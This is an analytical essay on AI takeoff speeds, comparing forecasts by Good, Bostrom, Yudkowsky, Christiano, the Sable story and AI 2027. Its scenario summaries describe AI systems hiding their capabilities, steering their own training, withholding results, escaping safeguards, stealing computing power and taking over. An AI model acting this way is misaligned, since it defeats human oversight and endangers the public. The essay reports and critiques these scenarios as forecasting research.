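# The fast-takeoff argument: steady AI progress, a sudden jump, and the question of what would cause it

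## What a fast takeoff is, and the four parts of the argument

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last, whether earlier trends would give any sign of it, and what would cause it. Those who expect a sudden takeoff (also called a "hard takeoff", "fast takeoff" or "foom") think AI could far surpass human ability before weaker AI has changed the world very much, while those who expect a gradual takeoff think somewhat weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then.

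Takeoff is usually timed from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary in how demanding they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight. One requires only that a system do most human professions as well as a typical person, while another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In one survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The definition also affects the measured length of a takeoff, since the same events make for a longer takeoff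 when timed from a less demanding definition.

Most accounts of takeoff also rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. A weak form already exists, in that AI systems help to write code, design experiments and supply training data for their successors. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues set the threshold for concern much higher, at the automation of all or nearly all of AI research and development. Much of the dispute about takeoff concerns what would happen between these two levels of automation.

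### The common form of the argument

Forecasts of a sudden takeoff vary in their details, but most of them have the same four parts:

1. Ordinary progress: AI improves for years at about the pace that its past would lead one to expect.
2. A trigger: some event or mechanism starts the jump.
3. A jump: AI goes far beyond human ability in a short time.
4. An outcome that others can neither catch up with nor correct. One AI system, or whoever controls it, ends up so far ahead that competitors and governments can no longer change the result.

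The fourth part is the reason people care about the argument. The argument depends most on the second part, because without it the first part gives no reason to expect the third. If AI has improved at an ordinary pace for years, the default forecast is that it will continue at that pace, and a forecaster who predicts something else needs to explain what would change.

Critics object that proponents of a sudden takeoff often omit this account or only name the trigger. Clara Collier made a broader complaint of this kind in *More Was Possible*, writing that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has "premises that aren't fully explained". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of a sudden takeoff, published the book in 2025. Critics of the trigger argument object that naming a process such as "recursive self-improvement" doesn't explain why it would take hold at a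 particular moment rather than build up over years, or why it would then carry AI so far.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group on the future of AI, makes both points. On timing, it considers whether AI might leap ahead because extra computing hardware yields outsized gains in ability. If hardware were so effective at improving AI, developers would presumably be using enormous amounts of it long before AGI. This would cause a jump only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, and the review finds no particular reason to expect that. On size, it notes that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. A feedback loop alone is therefore weak evidence for an explosion.

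Even if this objection to the argument is right, the forecast could still be true, because a jump could happen for reasons nobody has described. AI Impacts considers the question open. It says it would change its assessment of the feedback argument if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models of the loop that imply very fast growth.

Some proposed triggers are amplifiers, which could enlarge a jump already under way but could not start one. The clearest example is copying. Once a developer has one AGI system, it can run a great many copies with little extra effort. This looks like a sudden increase in the world's supply of intelligence, but all software is easy to copy. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to many machines quickly but only replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying would have dramatic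 effects if the first AGI were much better than whatever ran on those machines before, but then something other than copying must already have caused the jump.

### Three questions inside the word "fast"

"Fast takeoff" can mean that progress breaks with its earlier trend, that progress is steep, or that the takeoff is over within a short time. In practice, one can happen without the others. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a French AI safety centre's textbook, separates speed from continuity and allows every combination of the two. For example, capabilities can climb quickly along a predictable curve or slowly with surprising jumps.

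AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level one would expect from extrapolating the past, and it expresses the size in years of earlier progress. Suppose a test score has risen by 2 points a year, and a new system scores 20 points above the trend line. Those 20 points would have taken ten years at the old pace, so the release is a ten-year discontinuity. In the review's real example, a 2007 jump in the chess program ratings kept by the Swedish association SSDF was worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

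The measure involves some judgement, as the review acknowledges, because someone has to choose which past trend to extrapolate. If the score in the example had started rising by 5 points a year shortly before the release, and we used that rate as the trend, a gain of 20 points above it would be a four-year jump. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. The first Xootr scooter took the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in one step but isn't an interesting jump. The first AGI will also take the number of AGI systems from zero to one, but that alone wouldn't show a jump in what AI can do.

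Progress can become steep without any abrupt change in pace. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take about six and a half years. The next ten take about two years and three months, and the last of them takes about seven weeks. By then, the measure is more than eleven years ahead of a forecast based on the original twelve-month rate, though no single advance caused the gap.

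An intelligence explosion, the rapid escalation of ability that recursive self-improvement might produce, would probably have this shape. AI Impacts says that such an explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could feel like one to people living through it. So evidence that technologies rarely jump does not by itself rule out a very steep takeoff, and a good case for steep growth does not establish that progress would break from its trend.

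Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

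The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by calendar time in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Sarma and colleagues' summary, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. By that standard, Davidson's forecast would count as moderate. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring the interval instead by how much useful work people can get done in it, especially work on making AI safe. If AI tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, people could do far more safety research in a short interval than they could today. But the tools would have to help with safety research in particular, and decisions that depend on legislatures or public trust may not speed up as much.

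### Christiano's test

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the leading advocate of the gradual view, proposed a test based on world economic output. He counts takeoff as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year.

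The word "complete" is essential because it requires the four-year doubling to finish first. Without that requirement, almost any takeoff would count as slow. If output doubles within a single year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, assuming it did not shrink earlier. With the requirement, a takeoff counts as slow only if the world goes through a period of extraordinary but lesser growth before the most extreme growth begins. Christiano expects such a period. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his view that AI which is "merely very powerful" will come before incredibly powerful AI and will be enough for growth of, say, 50% a year, and that the gap between the two is likely to last years.

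"Slow" is an odd word for this kind of takeoff. Growth of 19% a year is nearly seven times the present rate and would double the world economy in four years. CeSIA reports that Christiano compared it to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. His slow takeoff may also bring large effects earlier than a sudden one, because the weaker systems that come first already matter. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word for this reason. It predicts that people will misread "slow" as meaning that advanced AI is far off, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

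Christiano's test can also classify steady AI growth as either slow or fast takeoff, depending on the growth rate, as a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times human output (the total goes from 2 units to 4). Over the four years before that, AI output had grown from almost nothing to 1 unit, so the total had nearly doubled. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only half of human output. The total has grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so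 the takeoff counts as fast.

Both curves are smooth, with no discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense and nothing that looks like a trigger. The output test therefore measures how steeply AI's effect on the economy rises, and it is an imperfect guide to whether progress in the technology has departed from its trend. The test can also mislead if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the definitions by capability and by output diverge in that case. World output could then stay on its old path through most of a takeoff, however smooth the improvement looked to people inside the laboratories.

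### Why the answer matters

The practical stakes are warning, correction and the concentration of power, and they do not all depend on the same sense of "fast".

How much warning people get depends mostly on what weaker systems do in public beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, people can see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate, and they have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives.

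People's ability to correct flaws in AI systems depends on how much they can do between one generation and the next. When users find a way around a language model's safeguards today, the developer can fix the weakness in the next version. CeSIA observes that in a fast takeoff, developers might have to solve all such problems before deployment, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards. Smooth progress helps somewhat, since lessons from weaker systems are more likely to apply to stronger ones, but it helps less if progress is so fast that the next system arrives before anyone has absorbed those lessons.

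AI Impacts suggests that one party would arguably need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That seems too strong if growth can become steep enough. A developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' systems if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Neither case involves a break in the trend. How much of that lead lasts would depend on how easily rivals could copy the leader's methods or buy access to its systems.

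These differences affect what it makes sense to do now. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff has reason to want the technical safety problems solved in advance, without trial and error, and to care a lot about who reaches advanced AI first. Someone who expects a gradual one has more reason to help governments and companies get better at steering a rapid succession of new technologies. As Astral Codex Ten notes, a gradual takeoff would offer many chances to influence events and no single place from which to control them.

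## What the best-known scenarios say about the moment of the jump

The complaint that forecasters rarely specify the trigger can partly be checked against their texts. Six of the best-known scenarios, written between 1965 and 2025, differ a great deal in how fully they specify it. An author can leave the trigger out, name only a kind of event ("the AI starts to improve itself"), describe how that event would start the jump, or describe this mechanism with quantities and dates.

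### A machine that can design machines

Good (1965) made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

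Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly assumes that each new machine goes on to design a better one. Even then, an explosion isn't certain, because the gains could quickly fizzle out. Ord counts such cases as recursive self-improvement too, and Good's two sentences do not exclude them.

For anyone looking for a trigger, the larger gap in Good's argument is at the start. A takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI, but Good's first ultraintelligent machine is already far beyond that, so his argument describes what might happen once a takeoff is largely over. He thought that to build the first machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he set out a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memories. But this is an account of ordinary research, and it doesn't explain why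 the result would be a machine far above human level rather than a mediocre one. The argument also gives no length of time for the explosion, although Good did estimate when the machine would arrive. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in a catalogue of AI forecasts, quotes his view that someone would more probably than not build it within the twentieth century.

Nearly fifty years later, Bostrom gave the loop a starting point. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on the speed of an intelligence explosion, he treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

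rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply nearly all of the effort. The system reaches what Bostrom calls the "crossover" when it supplies more of the effort than everyone else does. After that, each gain in ability noticeably increases the effort going into the next one.

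The same fraction shows why reaching the crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and improvement stays equally hard, intelligence grows exponentially. But if improvement also gets harder in the same proportion, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The crossover itself need not bring a sudden change either. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort. When an AI's contribution rises from 99 units to 101, it passes the crossover, but total effort rises by only 1%. Bostrom's argument for a sudden takeoff also requires improvement to be easy, or to become easy quickly.

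### Yudkowsky's "final set of changes"

Yudkowsky raised the critics' question himself in his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*. He noted that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, although the two share about 95% of their DNA. He took this as a slight hint that a few last changes can turn an adequate mind into a far better one. If so, he wrote, "it does demand the question of what those changes were".

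His short answer is about human evolution. One "obvious candidate" is reflection, the brain's ability to model or control itself. Another is a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which would have led our ancestors to use their existing brains differently. In the second case, he added, one wouldn't expect the same leap in AI development. He then dropped the subject, saying it could fill whole issues of a journal.

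In the essay, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent many more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five, and the AI has far more computing power for each later improvement. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where only the amount of uranium changes, but beyond a certain amount the chain reaction sustains itself.

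This is a real mechanism, and it explains why the jump would come when it did. It works only if the AI can seize or rent a large amount of computing power at once, beyond what its developers had already given it.

Yudkowsky expected "the real FOOM" at a different point, when an AI becomes able to do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI, not just edit its own code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the time an AI's design approached human level, but admitted that he didn't trust the guess. The essay gives little reason to think this ability would arrive all at once rather than over years in which AI did a growing share of the theory.

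Yudkowsky gave no duration. He thought real development would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to predict its course mathematically, so he made only the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM". A commenter replied that without numbers, Yudkowsky couldn't rule out a takeoff of six months while allowing one of an hour or a day. Yudkowsky answered that he was claiming only that AI would develop either much more slowly or much faster than the narrow range of speeds humans find manageable.

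Thirteen years later he described a more concrete sequence in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a debate between the two men. In this scenario, a company uses an AI internally for a dozen experiments and for some tentative help in building smaller AIs. The company then sets the next generation to work on itself, which produces an AI substantially better at rebuilding AIs. That AI then rebuilds itself. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing time, and the next system is "deeply general instead of shallowly general". This system works out that it should hide its capabilities from humans. It thinks covertly about better designs, builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet, and steals computing power for experiments until it reaches superintelligence.

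Most of these steps are easy to follow. Giving a promising system ten times the computing time, for example, is an ordinary business decision. The exception is the change from shallow to deep generality. Yudkowsky doesn't say what in the rebuilt system would cause this change, and every later step depends on it.

He doesn't say how long the sequence would take, but he says that, seen from outside, the world economy would grow at about 5% a year and then everybody would fall over dead within three seconds. Some of this suddenness comes from concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, because acting would get it caught, and would act only once it was sure of hiding everything. The effects on the world would be abrupt even if its ability to hide had improved smoothly, perhaps over a few hours.

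Yudkowsky warned against treating this story as central to his worldview. Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, and would have nearly as large an effect on the world. To show that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, Yudkowsky needed only one possible story in which an earlier system had 95% of the technology but little of the effect. So finding one of its steps implausible doesn't refute him. But the story isn't evidence that events are likely to go this way, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it was.

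### A method nobody has tried before

Bostrom's most abrupt possibility is a missing insight. If one key idea eludes AI developers for a long time while everything else they need falls into place, then an AI could go from below human level to radically above it once they find the idea. He adds two kinds of overhang that would make the leap larger. There may already be far more computing hardware than the new software needs, and an AI that learns to read with real understanding could quickly absorb what humans have written. The overhangs come with mechanisms. The insight doesn't, since Bostrom leaves open what it would be. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later built a scenario around one candidate, a learning method closer to the brain's.)

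Yudkowsky and Soares fill in the missing idea with an invented one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable by a method that nobody has used before. A video retelling changed many of the book's technical details, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes beside extracts from the book. In the original story, Sable has a long-term memory and mostly reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Its performance also follows a "parallel scaling law", so it improves as Sable runs on more machines. The extra machines work more like brains that share memories than like a crowd of people talking to each other.

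Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) for sixteen hours and gives it a large set of mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture. Sable processes a hundred number strings per second on each chip, or more than a trillion in total. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

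The story goes from this run to a takeover by definite steps:

1. Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that the content of its reasoning changes. Galvanic had tested its safeguards against escape on earlier models, and the one that should raise an alarm fails to do so.
2. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers the next day. It arranges its thoughts so that this training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep.
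3. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract too much attention.
4. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and overwrite the smaller model that the company is making from it. Sable also builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic eventually follows.

This is a much fuller account of a trigger than critics tend to allow. The jump happens when Galvanic combines a new method with an enormous run, which gives both a cause and a reason for the timing. The story is less convincing about why nobody predicted the jump. Galvanic's scientists would presumably have needed to run Sable at several sizes to find a scaling law, which describes how performance changes with size. Those runs should have given them some idea of what 200,000 chips would do, unless the important abilities appeared only near the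 full size.

In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like a scaled-up version of current AI. AI in Context made these changes from the book partly to show that a scenario can be risky without major design breakthroughs. That may be right about the danger, but the changes also remove most of the book's explanation of why Sable is so far ahead of earlier models.

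### A trigger with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) went much further than any earlier scenario in attaching numbers to the feedback loop. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up AI research, and it measures the speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times as fast.

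Through 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, two technical advances produce Agent-3, which can do the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. One advance lets the AI carry its reasoning forward as large sets of numbers instead of writing it out as text. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed.

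All this labour raises the multiplier only to 4, because research also needs experiments, which require computing power. The multiplier then reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. In the version where nobody slows down, artificial superintelligence, which the scenario defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman programmer.

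The two advances in March are the closest thing in the story to a trigger, but most of the multiplier's rise comes later and has a different cause. It goes from 4 to 50 because AI learns to do the rest of a researcher's job, including "research taste", the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this skill as hard to train, since results take longer to come back and there is less data to learn from. They explain the progress by saying that Agent-3 can quickly produce new training exercises for it. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. This step needs a fuller account more than any other in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues date each stage by estimating how long human researchers alone would take and then shortening the estimate to allow for help from AI, so the dates depend more on their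 quantitative models than on the story.

*AI 2027* describes its task as impossible and its scenario as one of many possible futures. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. The forecasts behind it at publication treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Its authors also say they are "not particularly attached" to this sequence of events. If AI doesn't learn to reason in numbers, for instance, they expect that something else may play a similar part. As with Yudkowsky's sketch, one wrong detail wouldn't refute the view behind the scenario, but its dates let readers check whether events are on schedule.

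### How the schedule has held up

AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. At 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group changed these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

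The amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, the measure closest to the trigger, also lagged. The main reason was that the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. A randomised trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found that experienced programmers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

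By August the group's estimate had risen to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had come in lower than predicted. The speed-up of research was still far behind the other measures. The group also marked down the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

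Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their view again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, according to the update, the AI-driven part of the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

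The newest estimate matters because it directly concerns the feedback loop. Most of the earlier grading tested the scenario's predictions for the period before the jump, which a forecaster could get right by extending trends and still be wrong about what follows. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end Anthropic might not be ahead of the scenario. The new evidence is also hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report.

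METR's estimate also rests on scores from well-specified tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicts. Zvi accepts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the November revision goes in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

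### How far the charge is true

All six scenarios mention a trigger. In the table, "named only" means the author names a kind of event without saying how it would happen or how it would start the jump.

| Scenario | Ordinary stretch | Trigger | From trigger to jump | Time taken | Left unexplained | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Research on the brain and on thought | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | It designs a better machine, which does the same | None given | How the first machine comes to be far above human level | Named only |
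| *Hard Takeoff*, 2008 | An AI improves itself slowly | A windfall of computing power, or the ability to do AI theory | Each improvement speeds up the next | None given | Why the ability to do AI theory would come all at once | Mechanism |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Humans do most of the work of improving AI | A missing insight or an overhang, at or near the crossover | AI supplies most of the effort while improvement stays easy | Minutes to days, if the takeoff is fast | What the insight is | Mechanism for the overhangs; insight named only |
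| Yudkowsky's sketch in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | AI helps with a company's experiments | A rebuilt AI becomes deeply general | It hides, copies itself and steals computing power | None given; the final catastrophe takes seconds | What makes the AI deeply general | Named only |
| Sable, 2025 | Galvanic trains and tests earlier models | Parallel scaling on 200,000 chips | It changes how it thinks, steers its own training and escapes control | 16 hours for the first run; longer for the takeover | Why smaller runs gave no warning | Mechanism |
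| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Trends continue through 2026 | Automated coding, after two technical advances | The research multiplier goes from 4 to 50 | Nine months | How AI acquires research judgement so quickly | Mechanism with quantities and dates |

So the claim that the trigger is "rarely specified" is too strong for these texts. It fits Good's argument and the decisive step in Yudkowsky's 2021 sketch. It partly fits Bostrom, who describes the general conditions for a jump more carefully than the event that would bring them about. It is wrong about the computing windfall in *Hard Takeoff* and about Sable, and clearly wrong about *AI 2027*. Whether a forecaster needs to name a trigger is a separate question.

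The criticism holds up better when it is limited to the stories with a sharper break, which mostly rely on a change that their writers can't yet describe, such as a key insight or the arrival of deep generality. *AI 2027* specifies its trigger best, but it also has the least obvious break. Its multiplier is already above 1 in early 2026 and climbs from there, so *AI 2027* doesn't have to explain why a feedback loop that had no effect before would suddenly start to work. Sable comes closest to having both a sharp break and a definite cause, but Yudkowsky and Soares invented that cause, parallel scaling, for the story, which gives no evidence that AI developers will find a method like it.

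## The case for a sudden jump

Forecasters who expect a sudden takeoff usually cite one or more of three causes. The returns from improving intelligence might cross a threshold. Someone might find a general method of thinking that AI has so far lacked. Or there might be a lot of spare computing power that such a method could use immediately.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good didn't say how much a smarter machine would gain from each round of redesign. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central question and frames it in terms of investment. An AI puts intellectual work into improving AI, which yields more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms. These let the AI do more intellectual work, which it can put into further improvements. Yudkowsky calls the gain from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

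Let k be the size of the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible (the symbol comes from the physics of nuclear chain reactions). A small change that moves k across the threshold of 1 can determine whether an AI soon stalls or keeps improving. If k is 0.9, an improvement of 1 unit leads to another of 0.9, then one of 0.81 and so on, for a total of only 10 units. If k is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

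Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities and gives an argument for each:

- Fizzle, with k below 1. On most tasks known to computer science, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts w units of work into itself might gain only log(w), and adding that gain to the next effort changes almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 the first time, 6.915 the second time, and then hardly moves. Engineers could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one, and hiring people would be cheaper.
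- Combustion, with k slightly above 1. People have always reinvested their discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding. AIs would join an economy of more than seven billion people, so no single system would contribute much of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that world output would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.
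- Explosion, with k well above 1 and each round of reinvestment taking little time.

Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion is that all past growth depended on brains that nobody could upgrade. People couldn't use the proceeds of farming, science and computing to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms that the neurons run. An AI could reinvest its gains in all of these improvements, so it should grow much faster than human economies do. It would also look for ways around obstacles. If better chips were slow to arrive, it could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing machines.

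A sudden takeoff needs quick returns as well as large ones. If every improvement had to wait for a new chip factory, k could be above 1 and the takeoff could still last many years. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI makes its first improvements without any new factories. By the time it runs out of such improvements, it is clever enough to work out how to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and then far better processors.

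One milestone in that story has since been reached by a specialised program, without an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky himself noted that AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program for predicting protein structures, was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining them. This suggests that specialised AI can achieve some of the feats that people once expected only from a runaway general system, though it doesn't refute the argument about reinvestment.

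The best objection to this trigger comes from the combustion case. Progress might speed up only slightly when k passes 1, as with Bostrom's crossover, because the first AI to reach that point would add little to the people and weaker AIs already at work. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people have no experience of recursive self-improvement, since they can't access their own documented source code or make copies of themselves to experiment on.

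This is a good reason to expect growth to become steeper than it has ever been, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden start, because AI might acquire these abilities one at a time while people still do most of the work. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and he thought nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate when the threshold would come.

### A general method that AI lacks until someone finds it

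In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky also describes a trigger that doesn't depend on self-improvement. He thinks a small change in design can be enough to produce a way of thinking that works across "whole swaths of domains at once", because so few genes separate humans from chimpanzees. He concludes that such ways of thinking exist from what people have done with their brains. Human brains evolved while our ancestors were chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, yet people later used the same kind of brain to build nuclear power plants.

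In his view, the AI systems of 2021 did not use such a method. He described GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a DeepMind system that could play many Atari games, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". They could do many things because training had taught them an enormous number of shallow patterns. If he was right, AI could improve for years in this way and then jump when someone found a deeper method.

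In 2022, Soares gave a closely related claim its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". He expected some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities extended far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate practice in each. His main worry was that its good behaviour would not extend as far, so the training that had made a weaker system helpful might have little effect on the stronger one. His argument does not require the AI to redesign itself.

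An obvious objection is that developers would first find a cruder version of the method, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky answers this objection with his best-known argument in the debate.

### Why 95% of the technology may not bring 10% of the effect

In 2021, Yudkowsky sketched an AI that rebuilds itself as a counterexample to the idea that an AI slightly worse than its successor must have nearly as large an effect. More generally, he distinguished between technology, ability and effect on the world. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system needn't have 95% of its ability, and an AI with 95% of the ability needn't have even 10% of the effect.

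AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is his example of how ability can jump while the underlying technology advances smoothly. Most of its technology was already standard in AI, including the matrix arithmetic, the basic components of its neural networks and the specialised chips. Its developers added little that was new, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

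He uses examples from business to argue that a small difference in technology can make a large difference in effect. He asks readers to name an older firm that shared 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, a slightly worse AI may not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. A useful AI might also change very little. If it designs vaccines in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because design is no longer the main source of delay.

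The argument shows that AI's effects need not grow in small steps just because the technology improves in small steps. It doesn't establish that the effects will come in a jump, or even that they usually do.

The business examples are weaker than they look. A rival with 95% of Bezos's ideas would probably earn little because its customers could use Amazon instead. A slightly worse AI that arrived a year before the better one would have no such competitor during that year, so people would use it. AlphaGo is the stronger example because it concerns ability rather than market share.

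In the passage Yudkowsky was answering, Christiano also argued that there is a general reason to expect smoother effects from AI. Developers will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness is likely to rise more steadily than something nobody was trying to improve. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Knowing that AI developers have different aims from evolution isn't enough to predict the curve their work will follow, and he thought Christiano was quietly assuming a particular one. But Yudkowsky didn't know the curve either. His examples show that a jump is possible, and anyone who thinks a jump is likely needs a further reason.

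### Byrnes's new learning algorithm

Byrnes (2025) offers such a reason in *Foom & Doom 1*, the most developed current version of the view. He expects the jump to come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. He doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, have this core or ever will. He states this last premise without defending it and says he could be wrong.

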